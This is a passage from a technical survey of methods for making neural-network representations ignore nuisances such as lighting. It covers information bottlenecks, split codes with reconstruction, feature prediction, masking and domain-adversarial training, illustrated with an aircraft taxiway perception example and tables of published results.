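| Compression | Information about the image | Information about the digit |
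|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | about 8 nats | 2.3 nats |
| β up to about 0.45 | 2.3 nats | 2.3 nats |
| β above about 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The uncompressed code held about 5.7 nats of information beyond the digit's identity, and even a small penalty removed nearly all of it. Achille and Soatto's bound implies that the code could then hold almost no information about nuisances in the training data, which is good evidence that the method can work. The code collapsed at β = 0.45 rather than at the theoretical value of 1, which Kolchinsky and colleagues attribute to practical details of training. Alemi and colleagues' networks collapsed at β = 0.01, so a value of β found for one network may not suit another.

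### Where the theory breaks down

Some early work claimed that ordinary training compresses without any penalty. In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) found that none of three such claims holds in general: that networks first fit the data and then compress it, that compression makes them perform well on new data, and that the randomness of training causes the compression.

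In an updated version, Saxe and colleagues found that networks do compress the irrelevant part of their input while learning the task, even though their total information about the input may keep rising. These findings are consistent with Achille and Soatto's bound, which applies to the code regardless of how training produced it. But they mean that a designer cannot count on ordinary training to reduce the surplus information to zero.

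A more basic objection is that I(z;x) may be infinite. A continuous quantity can have unlimited decimal places, and a network without noise may preserve them all. Amjad and Geiger proved in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2018) that for continuous inputs and many common smooth networks, I(z;x) is infinite for almost every setting of the weights. The bound then places no limit on nuisance information.

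Computing I(z;x) over a finite set of images does not help. If 100,000 equally likely images all have different codes, I(z;x) is log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, however similar the codes are. This value changes only when two images start or stop sharing a code, so small changes to the weights usually leave it constant and training has no gradient to follow.

The Gaussian encoder avoids both problems by adding noise, which makes the information finite and lets it vary smoothly. A vehicle's designers might prefer to switch the noise off in service so that the same image always gives the same estimate. The code would then be the mean μ, which can reveal more about a nuisance than the noisy code, and the bound calculated in training would no longer apply.

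Amjad and Geiger also show that the objective does not favour a convenient code over an awkward relabelling of it, because relabelling does not change the information a code carries. Suppose one code numbers five ranges of offset from left to right, and another numbers the same ranges in shuffled order. Both get the same score, but a small disturbance to the shuffled code could turn "far left" into "far right". The paper gives a similar example of two one-neuron networks with identical scores, only one of which fails when the input is slightly noisy.

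Adding noise to the code also partly solves this, because it favours codes that keep different answers far apart. Amjad and Geiger attribute the reported successes of bottleneck training to such changes rather than to the bottleneck principle, and recommend directly designing penalties for the desired properties.

Kolchinsky and colleagues found a related weakness in partly compressed codes. For example, a code could output the side of the line half the time, at random, and a blank otherwise. It would contain half a bit of information about the image and half a bit about the side, which is the best possible prediction for that amount of information. The code would therefore be optimal by the bottleneck's standard, even though a vehicle could not steer by it.

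They also proposed squaring the information penalty, which makes intermediate levels of compression reachable. On digits, raising β then merged the ten clusters into six, three and finally one. But the groupings were arbitrary, with one three-cluster code putting eight different digits together and other runs at the same β grouping them differently. Mutual information does not depend on distance, so an overcompressed offset code could merge the two edges of the taxiway as readily as two neighbouring positions.

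### Charging for useful information

The penalty applies to every bit, including bits about the offset. In the toy example this does no harm below β = 1, because each bit about the side reduces the prediction loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty does more harm when the evidence is weak. A worn line may be only loosely correlated with the offset, and by Wu and Fischer's result the optimal code drops any part of the task for which ρ² is below β.

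The conditional entropy bottleneck, which Fischer introduced in 2019, is the original objective with different weights, though it appears to solve this problem. It penalizes only I(z;x|y), the information about the image that remains once we know the answer, and I(z;x|y) = I(z;x) − I(z;y). Penalizing each bit of I(z;x|y) by one unit and rewarding each bit of I(z;y) by one unit gives the same optimum as β = ½. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* notes that Fischer reported better results than Alemi and colleagues, possibly because the new version does not hold the codes to a fixed Gaussian reference. Any gain would then come from a better approximation of the same objective.

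A bottleneck trained only on the offset also discards the information about fog that the speed controller needs. Split representations keep this information in a separate part of the code.

### A robot policy that lost task information

In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a variational bottleneck with a simple limit on the size of the code. Their robot controller, CoRP, produces arm movements from camera images and a written instruction. CoRP has 48.9 million parameters and succeeded in 97.0% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, about the same as a model with 3.3 billion parameters.

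CoRP's encoder divides each camera view into 256 patches and describes each with a token, a list of numbers. A further layer, the resampler, condenses these into 48 tokens, selecting information based on the instruction. The team trained versions with and without the resampler, and with and without a variational bottleneck, then tested each version on 40 tasks, with 50 trials per task. The tasks form four suites, and the table gives success rates in percent.

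| Version | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 89.6 | 99.6 | 55.8 | 87.6 | 83.2 |
| All tokens, variational bottleneck | 87.8 | 99.4 | 33.6 | 90.2 | 77.8 |
| 48 tokens | 98.2 | 99.4 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| 48 tokens, variational bottleneck | 87.8 | 99.2 | 33.0 | 83.6 | 75.9 |

The budget of 48 tokens per view raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. Adding a variational bottleneck to the 48 tokens cut success on the Goal suite from 95.8% to 33.0%. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. Without any instruction, success on this suite was 9.2%, about the 10% expected from choosing a task at random.

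Chen and colleagues argue that the KL penalty pulls every token towards the same reference distribution, regardless of which details the instruction makes important. To test this, they kept the image fixed, swapped the instruction and measured how much the visual tokens changed. The tokens changed by 49.7% with the 48-token budget, but by 13.6% after they added the bottleneck. With all 256 tokens and no bottleneck, the change was 5.4%.

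In some versions, the tokens identified the task but lacked information needed to perform it. With all tokens and the bottleneck, a classifier reading the tokens named the right Goal task 99.9% of the time, but the robot succeeded in only 33.6% of trials. With 48 tokens and the bottleneck, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.6%, so the tokens had also lost some information about which task to do.

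The comparison has several weaknesses. The team reports results for only one value of β, 4 × 10⁻⁸, and one training seed. It does not report a version with the noise but no penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty, the noise or a poor choice of β caused the damage. The 256-token version also receives the instruction differently, which may account for part of the gain from 83.2% to 97.0%. The 48 tokens contain 768 numbers each, or 36,864 numbers per view, so the token budget limits the code's size far more than its information in bits.

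LIBERO tests manipulation, not driving, under conditions similar to those in its training demonstrations. The study therefore shows that a bottleneck can reduce performance, but it does not test whether a bottleneck improves robustness to new lighting or weather, which is the main reason to use one.

Other experiments in the paper suggest that the encoder's training matters as much as compression. Keeping the pretrained encoder fixed, instead of adapting it to the tasks, reduced average success from 97.0% to 77.2%. The versions with the lowest training loss often did not control the robot best, so a designer choosing β should test the whole control loop.

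### Uses in driving

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) applied a bottleneck to a later stage of automated driving, predicting where a vehicle will go. The networks use the tracked past positions of the vehicle and the road users around it, not camera images. Data on many of the surrounding road users made the predictions worse. In one network, removing all the unhelpful road users from the input reduced the average error from 1.05 to 0.96 metres, but identifying them required knowing the vehicle's true path.

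The team added a conditional bottleneck that penalizes information about surrounding road users beyond what the vehicle's own path already provides. They chose β by searching between 0.01 and 100. Error is the average distance between the true path and the closest of several predicted paths. Sensitivity is the average percentage change in error after the team either added noise to the paths (the first two networks) or removed road users that people had labelled irrelevant (the next two). The figures can be compared within a row but not between datasets.

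| Network | Error without bottleneck | Error with bottleneck | Sensitivity without | Sensitivity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 | 1.042 | 1.48 | 1.33 |
| LAformer | 0.948 | 0.985 | 2.06 | 0.71 |
| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 | 12.7 | 11.6 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 | 17.0 | 14.8 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 | not reported | not reported |

Accuracy improved slightly in three networks and got worse in two. QEANet's improvement was smaller than the variation between training runs. Sensitivity fell in all four networks where the team measured it, most in LAformer, which also became less accurate.

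The bottleneck also made the networks less sensitive to relevant road users. With it, the change in error from removing road users that people had labelled relevant fell from 61.7% to 58.1% for MTR and from 72.7% to 65.6% for EDA. These are relative reductions of about 6% and 10%, compared with 9% and 13% for irrelevant road users. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck made the networks more robust in general but no better at telling which road users matter.

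## Training with reconstruction

A reconstruction objective rewards a network for rebuilding its input from its code, so it seems poorly suited to making the network ignore anything. In the toy taxiway example, a decoder needs all three bits to rebuild the image, including the two about the light, so a code that allows perfect reconstruction has to keep the information about the light.

Reconstruction can still help if the decoder gets information about the lighting from somewhere other than the code used for steering. That information can come from a second code that holds whatever the task does not need, or from a label that describes the lighting. Designers can also have the decoder rebuild features computed by another network instead of pixels.

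### Splitting the code

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018), Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues divide the code into a task code z and a remainder code r. Their method, UAI, needs no nuisance labels.

1. The encoder computes z and r from the image x.
2. A predictor estimates the offset y from z alone.
3. The program switches off random components of z (dropout). A decoder then rebuilds the image from the damaged z and the intact r.
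4. Two further networks, the disentanglers, try to predict r from z and z from r. Training adjusts the encoder to make both of them fail.

The encoder, predictor and decoder minimise

L = α L_pred + β L_dec + γ L_dis,

where the terms measure the error in the offset, the error in the rebuilt image, and how well the disentanglers succeed. On every dataset the team used α = 100, β = 0.1 and γ = 1, and updated the disentanglers five times for each update of the other networks.

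Dropout makes z an unreliable place to store the light, so the decoder reconstructs the input better if r holds it. The third loss then penalises z for duplicating anything in r. Because the remainder code r captures the nuisances, nobody has to list them by hand. In the toy example, z would end up encoding the side and r the light.

Without dropout, z could hold the whole image and r nothing, and without the disentanglers, both codes could hold information about the lighting. Jaiswal and colleagues advise starting with α much larger than β and raising β for as long as predictions improve. Beyond that point, the reconstruction loss starts to pull task information out of z and into r, as *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (2019) also warns.

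The team compared UAI with *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (2017), which trains the encoder against a discriminator that uses nuisance labels. After training, they tested how well a probe could predict the nuisance from z. The table gives accuracies in percent, along with the chance level if all categories were equally common.

| Images | Task and nuisance | Task, UAI | Task, labelled method | Nuisance read, UAI | Nuisance read, labelled method | Chance |
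|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | person, lighting | 95 | 89 | 24 | 57 | 20 |
| Chairs | type, direction | 74 | 68 | 34 | 69 | 25 |
| Rotated digits | digit, angle | 97.7 | 95.8 | 33.8 | 38.4 | 20 |

As the design intended, the nuisance information had moved into r, from which probes predicted it with 89%, 73% and 77% accuracy. On the digits, probes predicted the angle from a plain network's code 58.6% of the time. The split with dropout but no disentanglers reduced this to 40.9%, and adding the disentanglers reduced it to 33.8%.

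To see how the methods handle nuisances that no engineer listed, the team also tested the networks trained on rotated digits on digits with thinner or thicker strokes. The labelled method, which had labels only for rotation, did worse than a plain network at all four stroke settings. With the thickest strokes, it scored 51.9%, the plain network 53.4% and UAI 60.6%.

Because the disentanglers use squared error, they detect only whether z shifts the average value of r. For example, if z indicated that a component of r was far from zero but not whether it was positive or negative, the best prediction would still be zero and the loss would not change.

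### Compression with a second code

Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning*, replaced the dropout and the disentanglers with explicit information terms. Their method, DSF, maximises

α I(z;y) + I(x;z,r) − λ I(z;x) − γ I(z;r).

The first two terms reward predicting the offset from z and rebuilding the image from both codes. The third is the bottleneck's penalty on information in z, and the fourth penalises overlap between the codes. The paper shows that UAI is a looser version of this objective, in which the noise on z limits I(z;x) only indirectly.

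The overlap is hard to compute directly. But the encoder calculates both codes from the image alone, so they share nothing beyond what the image gives them, and

I(z;r) = I(z;x) + I(r;x) − I(x;z,r).

In the toy example, if z holds the side and r holds the light, the overlap is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 bits. If z holds the whole image and r holds the light, the overlap is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 bits because both codes store the light. One version of DSF therefore reduces the overlap by compressing both codes while keeping the rebuilt image accurate. Another, DSF-H, uses a statistical measure of dependence, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion.

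For I(z;x), DSF uses a type of noise built from the codes of other training images. This gives an exact formula, whereas Alemi and colleagues had only an upper bound. The team also trained a version with this compression but without the second code or reconstruction. The table shows results in percent for the chairs and for a larger set of faces from 264 people.

| Method | Person | Lighting read from z | Pose read from z | Chair type | Direction read from z |
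|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAI | 82 | 61 | 32 | 74 | 34 |
| Compression only | 83 | 25 | 20 | 84 | 25 |
| DSF-H | 87 | 25 | 20 | 88 | 25 |
| Chance | | 25 | 20 | | 25 |

UAI had nearly removed lighting information on the small face dataset, but here a probe could still identify the lighting 61% of the time. Compression alone reduced the probe's accuracy to chance for every nuisance variable. Adding the second code and the reconstruction loss kept it there and raised task accuracy by four percentage points on both datasets. On digits rotated by 65 degrees, beyond the 45 degrees seen in training, task accuracy rose from 70.7% to 73.2%.

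In these experiments, the bottleneck removed the nuisances and reconstruction helped preserve the task information. Reconstruction is useful because compression tends to remove task information along with the nuisances, as it did in Chen and colleagues' robot controller. The evidence comes from small, clean images, and the probes had only two layers, so a larger probe might have detected nuisance information that these missed.

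A vehicle may need more than two codes. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) uses three, one each for the task, the known nuisances and the unknown nuisances. A speed controller could then read fog from the code for known nuisances while the offset estimator ignored that code.

### Giving the decoder the label

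If the training data record the nuisance, the decoder can receive it directly. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a single code z and gives the decoder both z and the nuisance label n. On a taxiway, n might be the sun's position, which engineers can calculate from the time, place and heading of each recording. Since the decoder already receives the sun's position, storing it in z as well doesn't improve the rebuilt image, and a compression penalty discourages it.

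The method rests on an upper bound on I(z;n).

1. By the chain rule, I(z;n) = I(z;x) − I(z;x|n) + I(z;n|x).
2. The encoder sees only the image, so once x is known, n says nothing more about z. The last term is zero.
3. By definition, I(z;x|n) = H(x|n) − H(x|z,n). Substituting this gives I(z;n) = I(z;x) − H(x|n) + H(x|z,n).
4. No decoder can have an average loss below H(x|z,n), where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the true image. Therefore

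I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − H(x|n) + reconstruction loss.

The toy example shows how the terms balance with the best possible decoder. Given the light, one bit of information about the image remains unknown, so H(x|n) = 1.

| Code | I(z;x) | H(x given n) | Reconstruction loss | Bound on I(z;n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Side of the line | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
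| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The side and the constant both reach zero, so the designer still needs a prediction loss to choose between them. The full objective maximises

I(z;y) − (β + λ) I(z;x) + λ E[log p(x|z,n)],

where λ sets the weight on invariance. Unlike the bottleneck bound of Achille and Soatto, this one doesn't require n to be independent of y. If they are correlated, however, driving I(z;n) to zero destroys task information, as Zhao and colleagues' limits show.

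H(x|n) is a fixed property of the data, so the optimiser can ignore it and still use the bound to reduce leakage. But nobody knows the value of H(x|n) for real camera images, so engineers can't use the bound to calculate how many bits of leakage remain.

Moyer and colleagues also relate adversarial training to the identity I(z;n) = H(n) − H(n|z). The designer can train an adversary to predict n from z and use its loss as an estimate of H(n|z). Unless the adversary is the best possible one, its loss is higher than H(n|z), which makes the leakage look smaller than it is.

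They tested this on 45,222 census records, where the task was to predict a financial outcome while hiding gender. After training each encoder, they trained a new adversary on its codes.

| Method | Task accuracy (%) | Gender predicted from the code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 75.2 | 67.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.1 | 88.8 |
| Label given to the decoder | 84.2 | 77.6 |

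The adversary used during training had predicted gender poorly, but the new one predicted it easily. Giving the label to the decoder reduced the leakage but left it ten points above guessing. On a second dataset of 1,000 credit records, the methods performed about equally. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the low leakage that the inventors of the adversarial method had reported, and they acknowledge that their own adversary may have been stronger.

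The method did less well on images. When Jaiswal and colleagues applied it to the larger face dataset, it recognised the person 51% of the time when trained to remove lighting and 46% when trained to remove pose, compared with 87% for DSF-H. A probe still identified the lighting correctly 44% of the time.

### Keeping every cue for the offset

The nuisance-extended information bottleneck of Jeong and colleagues has the same two codes as DSF but a different aim. It is meant to stop a network from relying on a shortcut such as brightness and dropping the painted line. Its objective is to maximise

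I(z;y) − β I(z;x) − I(r;y) + α I(x;z,r).

The new term, −I(r;y), penalizes any information about the offset in the remainder code r. The decoder needs the painted line to rebuild the image, but the line reveals the offset, so encoding it in r is penalized. The line should therefore end up in z, even if brightness already predicts the offset fairly well.

Jeong and colleagues support this with a lemma about corrupted images that show the answer, y, as clearly as the originals. If z and r together determine the image, r contains no information about y, and z and r are independent, then z is supposed to contain all of the image's information about y.

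The lemma needs a further condition, because a shortcut can satisfy it. In the earlier example, left-of-line images are usually bright and right-of-line images are usually dim. Let z be the light, and let r record whether the image follows this pattern. Together they determine the image. The pattern holds 90% of the time on each side and in each light, so r is independent of the side and independent of z. Yet z carries only 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the side. Requiring z and r to be independent among images with the same offset rules out this shortcut. On the training images, the reward for predicting y also favours the side over the light.

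In practice the team minimises a sum of four losses:

- the variational bottleneck loss of Alemi and colleagues
- the squared error of the rebuilt image, relative to the image's overall magnitude
- a loss that trains r until a small network reading it can do no better than give every answer equal probability
- a loss that trains z and r together until a discriminator cannot distinguish them from independent Gaussian noise

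The encoder computes both codes from the averages and variances of features at several depths, because the fine detail needed to rebuild an image is often gone by the last layers.

The team tested classifiers on small photographs in ten categories, with corruptions such as fog, blur and changes in brightness. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | Clean images | Average over corruptions | Most severe corruptions |
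|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.1 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| Variational bottleneck | 6.0 | 15.2 | 24.9 |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck | 5.0 | 12.3 | 19.5 |
| PixMix | 5.4 | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| Nuisance-extended bottleneck with PixMix | 4.7 | 8.1 | 11.4 |

PixMix mixes training images with patterns from an outside collection. It reduced corruption errors more than the new objective did, and combining the two worked best. The benefit was much smaller on ImageNet's full-size photographs, where corruption error fell from 65.9% to 65.2% for a small network and from 58.6% to 57.5% for a larger one. When the team placed objects on random backgrounds, the small network's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.5%.

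The objective also helped with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image to guarantee that small changes cannot alter the result. At one size of change, 56.8% of images had a correct, guaranteed answer with this objective, compared with 39.6% with the variational bottleneck.

The remainder code r also helps with novelty detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. AUROC measures the probability that a detector rates a random novel image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. On a benchmark where corrupted images of familiar objects still count as familiar, the best earlier method averaged 78.4% over four sets of novel images. The new network averaged 82.4% using only the classifier's outputs, and 87.2% when the detector also checked how unusual r was.

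This is a reason to keep r in a vehicle's perception system. If the system's domain is limited to clear weather and snow falls on a taxiway, r should change even if the offset estimate doesn't, and a runtime monitor could respond. The monitor would not catch everything, however. In another test, adding r raised detection of house numbers from 90% to 98% but did not help with photographs that resembled the training set.

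### Why pixels are a poor target

All these methods reconstruct pixels, and a pixel loss depends on how much of the picture changes, regardless of how much the change matters. Suppose a greyscale image has 76,800 pixels and the centreline covers 1% of them, each 0.4 brighter than the tarmac on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving the line out of the reconstruction adds 768 × 0.4² ≈ 123 to the squared error. Getting the overall brightness wrong by only 0.05 adds 76,800 × 0.05² = 192. A decoder with limited capacity would therefore reduce the error more by recording the brightness than by recording the line.

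In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) measured this effect on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs. They separated each image into components ordered by how much each varies across the dataset. A classifier given only the top components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. Given only the bottom components, which account for 20% of the variance, it reached 55%.

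Networks that learn by reconstruction learn the top components first and the more useful ones only after long training. Low reconstruction error also doesn't indicate a good code, since networks with the same error ranged from 50% to almost 90% accuracy on a ten-category task. The mismatch between reconstruction and classification was small for objects without a background. It grew with finer categories, higher resolution and realistic backgrounds, and a taxiway image is nearly all background.

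Balestriero and LeCun prove that training a network to fill in hidden patches of an image can improve the match between reconstruction and perception, but adding Gaussian noise to the pixels cannot. The benefit of hiding patches depends on their shape and size and on the dataset.

### Predicting features instead

A joint-embedding method compares codes instead of reconstructing the image. It makes two altered versions of an image, for example with different brightness, and trains the encoder to give them similar codes. A further constraint keeps the codes of different images apart, since otherwise the encoder could solve the task perfectly by giving every image the same code.

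*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) analyses when each approach discards irrelevant features. Both need the training data to be altered in ways that resemble the real nuisance, but reconstruction works with a poorer match when the irrelevant features are weak, and joint embedding does when they are strong. Sunlight changes nearly every pixel of a taxiway image, which favours joint embedding. The proofs cover only linear networks and nuisances that add Gaussian noise in directions separate from the useful signal, but experiments with deep networks on heavily corrupted images gave consistent results.

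They also found that a linear model trained on enough examples with labelled offsets learns to ignore the noise whatever alterations the designer chose, but that more images cannot make up for badly chosen alterations when there are no labels.

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) avoid designing alterations by hand. In the version that *Social-JEPA* (2026) describes, an encoder computes a code for a visible part of the data and another for a target, such as a hidden part or the next video frame. A predictor p then estimates the target's code from the visible part's code, and training minimises

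‖p(z_visible) − z_target‖²,

treating z_target as fixed. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) reports that methods of this kind tend to learn more abstract features than methods that fill in pixels.

It is less clear which features such a code keeps. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, 2026) shows in controlled experiments that a JEPA can come to represent unpredictable features better if they help to predict others, as a traffic light's colour helps to predict whether traffic will stop. Earlier theories held that a JEPA keeps whatever is predictable, which raised the worry that it would drop the light because nobody can predict when it will change.

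A predictable feature can still be irrelevant to the task. The sun's position and the aircraft's shadow change slowly and are easy to predict from one frame to the next, so training encourages a JEPA to keep them. The JEPA may discard the flicker of wet tarmac, but the designer still needs a task loss or a bottleneck to remove the shadow.

### Rebuilding features from a driving network's code

*NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied feature prediction to a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. The network divides each of four camera views into 2,940 patches and condenses them into 16 scene tokens, and the planner receives only those tokens. When the network was trained only on planning, the tokens became nearly identical.

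NTR (Neural Token Reconstruction) adds a second task during training.

1. The program hides 30% of the patches and the encoder computes the scene tokens from the rest.
2. A teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's, processes the full image and produces a feature vector for every patch.
3. A small decoder predicts the teacher's features for the hidden patches, using only the scene tokens and the patches' positions.
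4. Training minimises the planning loss plus the average absolute error of these predictions.

The tokens have to hold enough information to describe the hidden patches, because the decoder has no other source of visual information. A separate segmentation model marks vehicles, people, traffic lights and road, and the program mostly hides patches in those areas to avoid using the tokens' capacity on sky. Road makes up 71% of the marked area and traffic lights 0.4%, so the team halved the weight on road.

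Li and colleagues compared several reconstruction targets on driving data from Waymo. The score is based on human ratings, from 0 to 10, of possible paths.

| What the decoder rebuilds | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.652 |
| Pixels | 7.739 |
| Codes from an image-compression network | 7.866 |
| The teacher's features | 7.974 |

Rebuilding the teacher's features also reduced the average distance from the true path over five seconds, from 2.57 to 2.15 metres. Choosing the hidden patches at random gave a score of 7.817. Penalising similarity between tokens made them even more varied than NTR did but gave a score of only 7.695, so variety alone does not explain the gain.

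Averaging the patches, with no learned compression, scored 7.865 without reconstruction, and NTR added only 0.017. Much of NTR's gain therefore came from fixing a weakness in the learned tokens. Two full training runs with NTR that differed only in their random seed scored 7.998 and 7.945 on the test set, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The matched planner without NTR scored 7.715 on the same set.

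NTR makes each training pass through the data 1.5 to 2 times slower but does not change the network that runs in the car. Li and colleagues tried it on a real vehicle and describe those drives as a deployment check, not a statistical test of safety. NTR addresses the opposite problem from UAI. It keeps a narrow code from losing useful information, but nothing in its loss removes information about lighting. The team did not test whether the tokens reveal nuisances.

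### Masking features without reconstruction

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, argue that neither compression nor reconstruction is aimed at the nuisance itself. They consider a robot that learns from human demonstrations. Its state s consists of relevant features μ, such as the position of a block, and nuisance features n, such as the colour of the table. The chain rule splits the bottleneck's charge into two parts:

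I(s;z) = I(μ;z) + I(n;z|μ).

Only the second part concerns the nuisance. The first part penalises the code for storing the block's position. Reconstructing the whole state has the opposite fault, because it rewards the code for storing the table's colour.

The argument about compression is about tuning. The penalty on useful bits does harm only if β is too high for the strength of the evidence, and the designer does not know the right β in advance. The argument about reconstruction applies to a single code that must rebuild everything. A split code avoids this problem by storing the table's colour in r.

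TransMASK multiplies every state by the same matrix M, so that z = Ms, and trains M together with the robot's controller to copy the demonstrated actions. The weights in each row of M are positive and add up to one, so putting more weight on the table's colour leaves less for the block's position. Training favours the block's position because the controller needs it to copy the actions accurately. The method adds no loss term and has no β to choose.

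It does require a state whose features are already separate. The team used bounding boxes around each object, along with features from an image network and the robot's own position. They compared TransMASK with ordinary imitation and with three other ways of learning a code:

- a variational autoencoder whose decoder outputs actions instead of images
- CLASS, which gives similar codes to observations that precede similar sequences of actions
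- VINN, which learns matching codes for altered copies of an image, then averages the actions from the most similar demonstrations

CLASS and VINN do not use reconstruction. On a taxiway, the principle behind CLASS would group images that require the same steering, regardless of lighting. It might also group images with different offsets, because an aircraft left of the line but already turning back can need the same steering as one on the line.

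In simulation, each method attempted three tasks 100 times on the original table and 100 times on a different table under changing light. TransMASK did best on all three tasks on the original table. On the new table, every method's performance fell by at least 45%, but TransMASK usually remained ahead. The authors suspect that small weights remaining on the image features allowed the changed lighting to affect performance. Real-robot tests, with 20 to 25 demonstrations per task, gave a similar ranking, though TransMASK's lead over CLASS on the changed table was slight. CLASS and VINN had an advantage in these comparisons because half of their demonstrations came from the changed scene.

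The size of the benefit is uncertain. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of at least 30% in unfamiliar scenes, while its introduction gives about 9%. No baseline reconstructed images or states, so the case against full reconstruction is supported only by argument, not by experiment.

The mask is attractive for verification because z cannot depend on a feature once an engineer sets the corresponding column of M to exactly zero after training. But this guarantee covers only the feature as computed. For example, low sun could still shift the bounding box around the painted line, and the mask would pass the error on.

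### Choosing a design

DSF's results suggest starting with compression alone, since it already reduced the listed nuisances to chance level in those tests. Reconstruction is worth adding if compression lowers accuracy too much, or if another part of the vehicle can use the information the offset code leaves out.

| Situation on the taxiway | Design to try | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisances unlabelled, speed controller or monitor needs them | Split code (DSF) | Offset information moves into r, or light stays in z |
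| Sun position recorded for every image | Label given to the decoder | Unrecorded effects such as cloud shadow stay in z |
| Training data may contain shortcuts | Nuisance-extended bottleneck | A shortcut survives because no image contradicts it |
| A narrow code loses detail that the controller needs | Feature reconstruction (NTR) | The code keeps predictable nuisances such as shadows |
| Detector already outputs separate features | Mask (TransMASK) | Lighting errors enter through the detector |

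A split code lets the engineer check for misplaced offset information. The engineer takes z from an image with the aircraft left of the line and r from one with the aircraft right of it, then rebuilds a picture from the pair. The line should appear where it was in the image that supplied z. Jeong and colleagues made this kind of swap with photographs and found that, in an earlier split-code method, changing r could change which object the picture showed. The check depends on the decoder, which may draw a plausible line that neither code specifies, so the engineer should also measure the offset error directly.

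The decoder, disentanglers and discriminators run only during training, so they add nothing to the network in the vehicle. But if a monitor or speed controller reads r, the part of the encoder that computes r has to stay in the network, and it needs its own requirements and verification.

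## Training with nuisances that are labelled or can be varied

Most compression and reconstruction methods work without labels for the nuisance, but engineers often know how it varies in their data or can vary it themselves. A recording may carry a weather tag, a test vehicle may have driven the same taxiway by day and by night, and a simulator can move the sun without changing anything else. Training can then target a nuisance such as lighting directly, instead of penalising every bit of information in the code.

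### Removing a tagged nuisance with an adversary

Suppose a team has daylight images with measured offsets and dusk images without them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three networks on such data. An encoder computes the code z, a predictor estimates the offset from z, and an adversary predicts from z whether the image came from daylight or dusk. The encoder minimises

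L = L_pred − λ L_adv,

where L_pred is the offset error on the daylight images and L_adv is the adversary's error on both sets. The adversary minimises L_adv, so the two pull in opposite directions.

A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary lets one ordinary training step update both. The layer passes the code forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient (the direction of change for each parameter) by −1 as it passes back through the network. The same step therefore improves the adversary and changes the encoder to make the adversary worse.

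The method rests on a bound for classification, which would apply to an offset divided into ranges. Leaving out terms for the limited number of images, it is

error at dusk ≤ error in daylight + d + β.

Here d measures how well a classifier can separate daylight codes from dusk codes, and β is the lowest combined error that any single predictor achieves on both. Engineers can estimate d as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate the two. An error rate of 10% gives d = 1.6, and random guessing, with an error rate of 50%, gives d = 0. If every input gets the same code, d is also 0, but β is large because no predictor can find the line from that code.

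If the aircraft was mostly left of the line in daylight and mostly right of it at dusk, making the daylight and dusk codes match removes information about which side it was on. This follows from Zhao and colleagues' limits. The team should first balance the offsets across the two sets, which is hard when nobody measured the dusk offsets.

### Why a weak adversary gives false comfort

An adversary that scores no better than chance may be too weak to find the nuisance in the code. Suppose the first component of a code is +1 left of the line and −1 right of it, and the second equals the first in bright light and its negative in dim light. Multiplying the two reveals the light exactly. But a logistic regression only adds up weighted components, so if all four combinations of side and light are equally common, its best fit always gives bright and dim a probability of one half each. Ganin and colleagues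 use a logistic regression as the adversary in their simplest network. For deeper networks, they require an adversary at least as flexible as the predictor.

A fresh classifier can recover information that the adversary missed, even if it is no more flexible than the adversary. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of Twitter messages while an adversary removed information about the writer's race. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. A fresh classifier of the same design, trained on the finished codes, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on messages that the adversarial training had not used. A likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against one adversary's current weights, while a fresh classifier is trained on a code that no longer changes.

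Using a larger adversary, weighting the adversarial loss more heavily and training against several adversaries at once each reduced the leakage, but none removed it. These experiments used text, though Moyer and colleagues found the same gap in census records.

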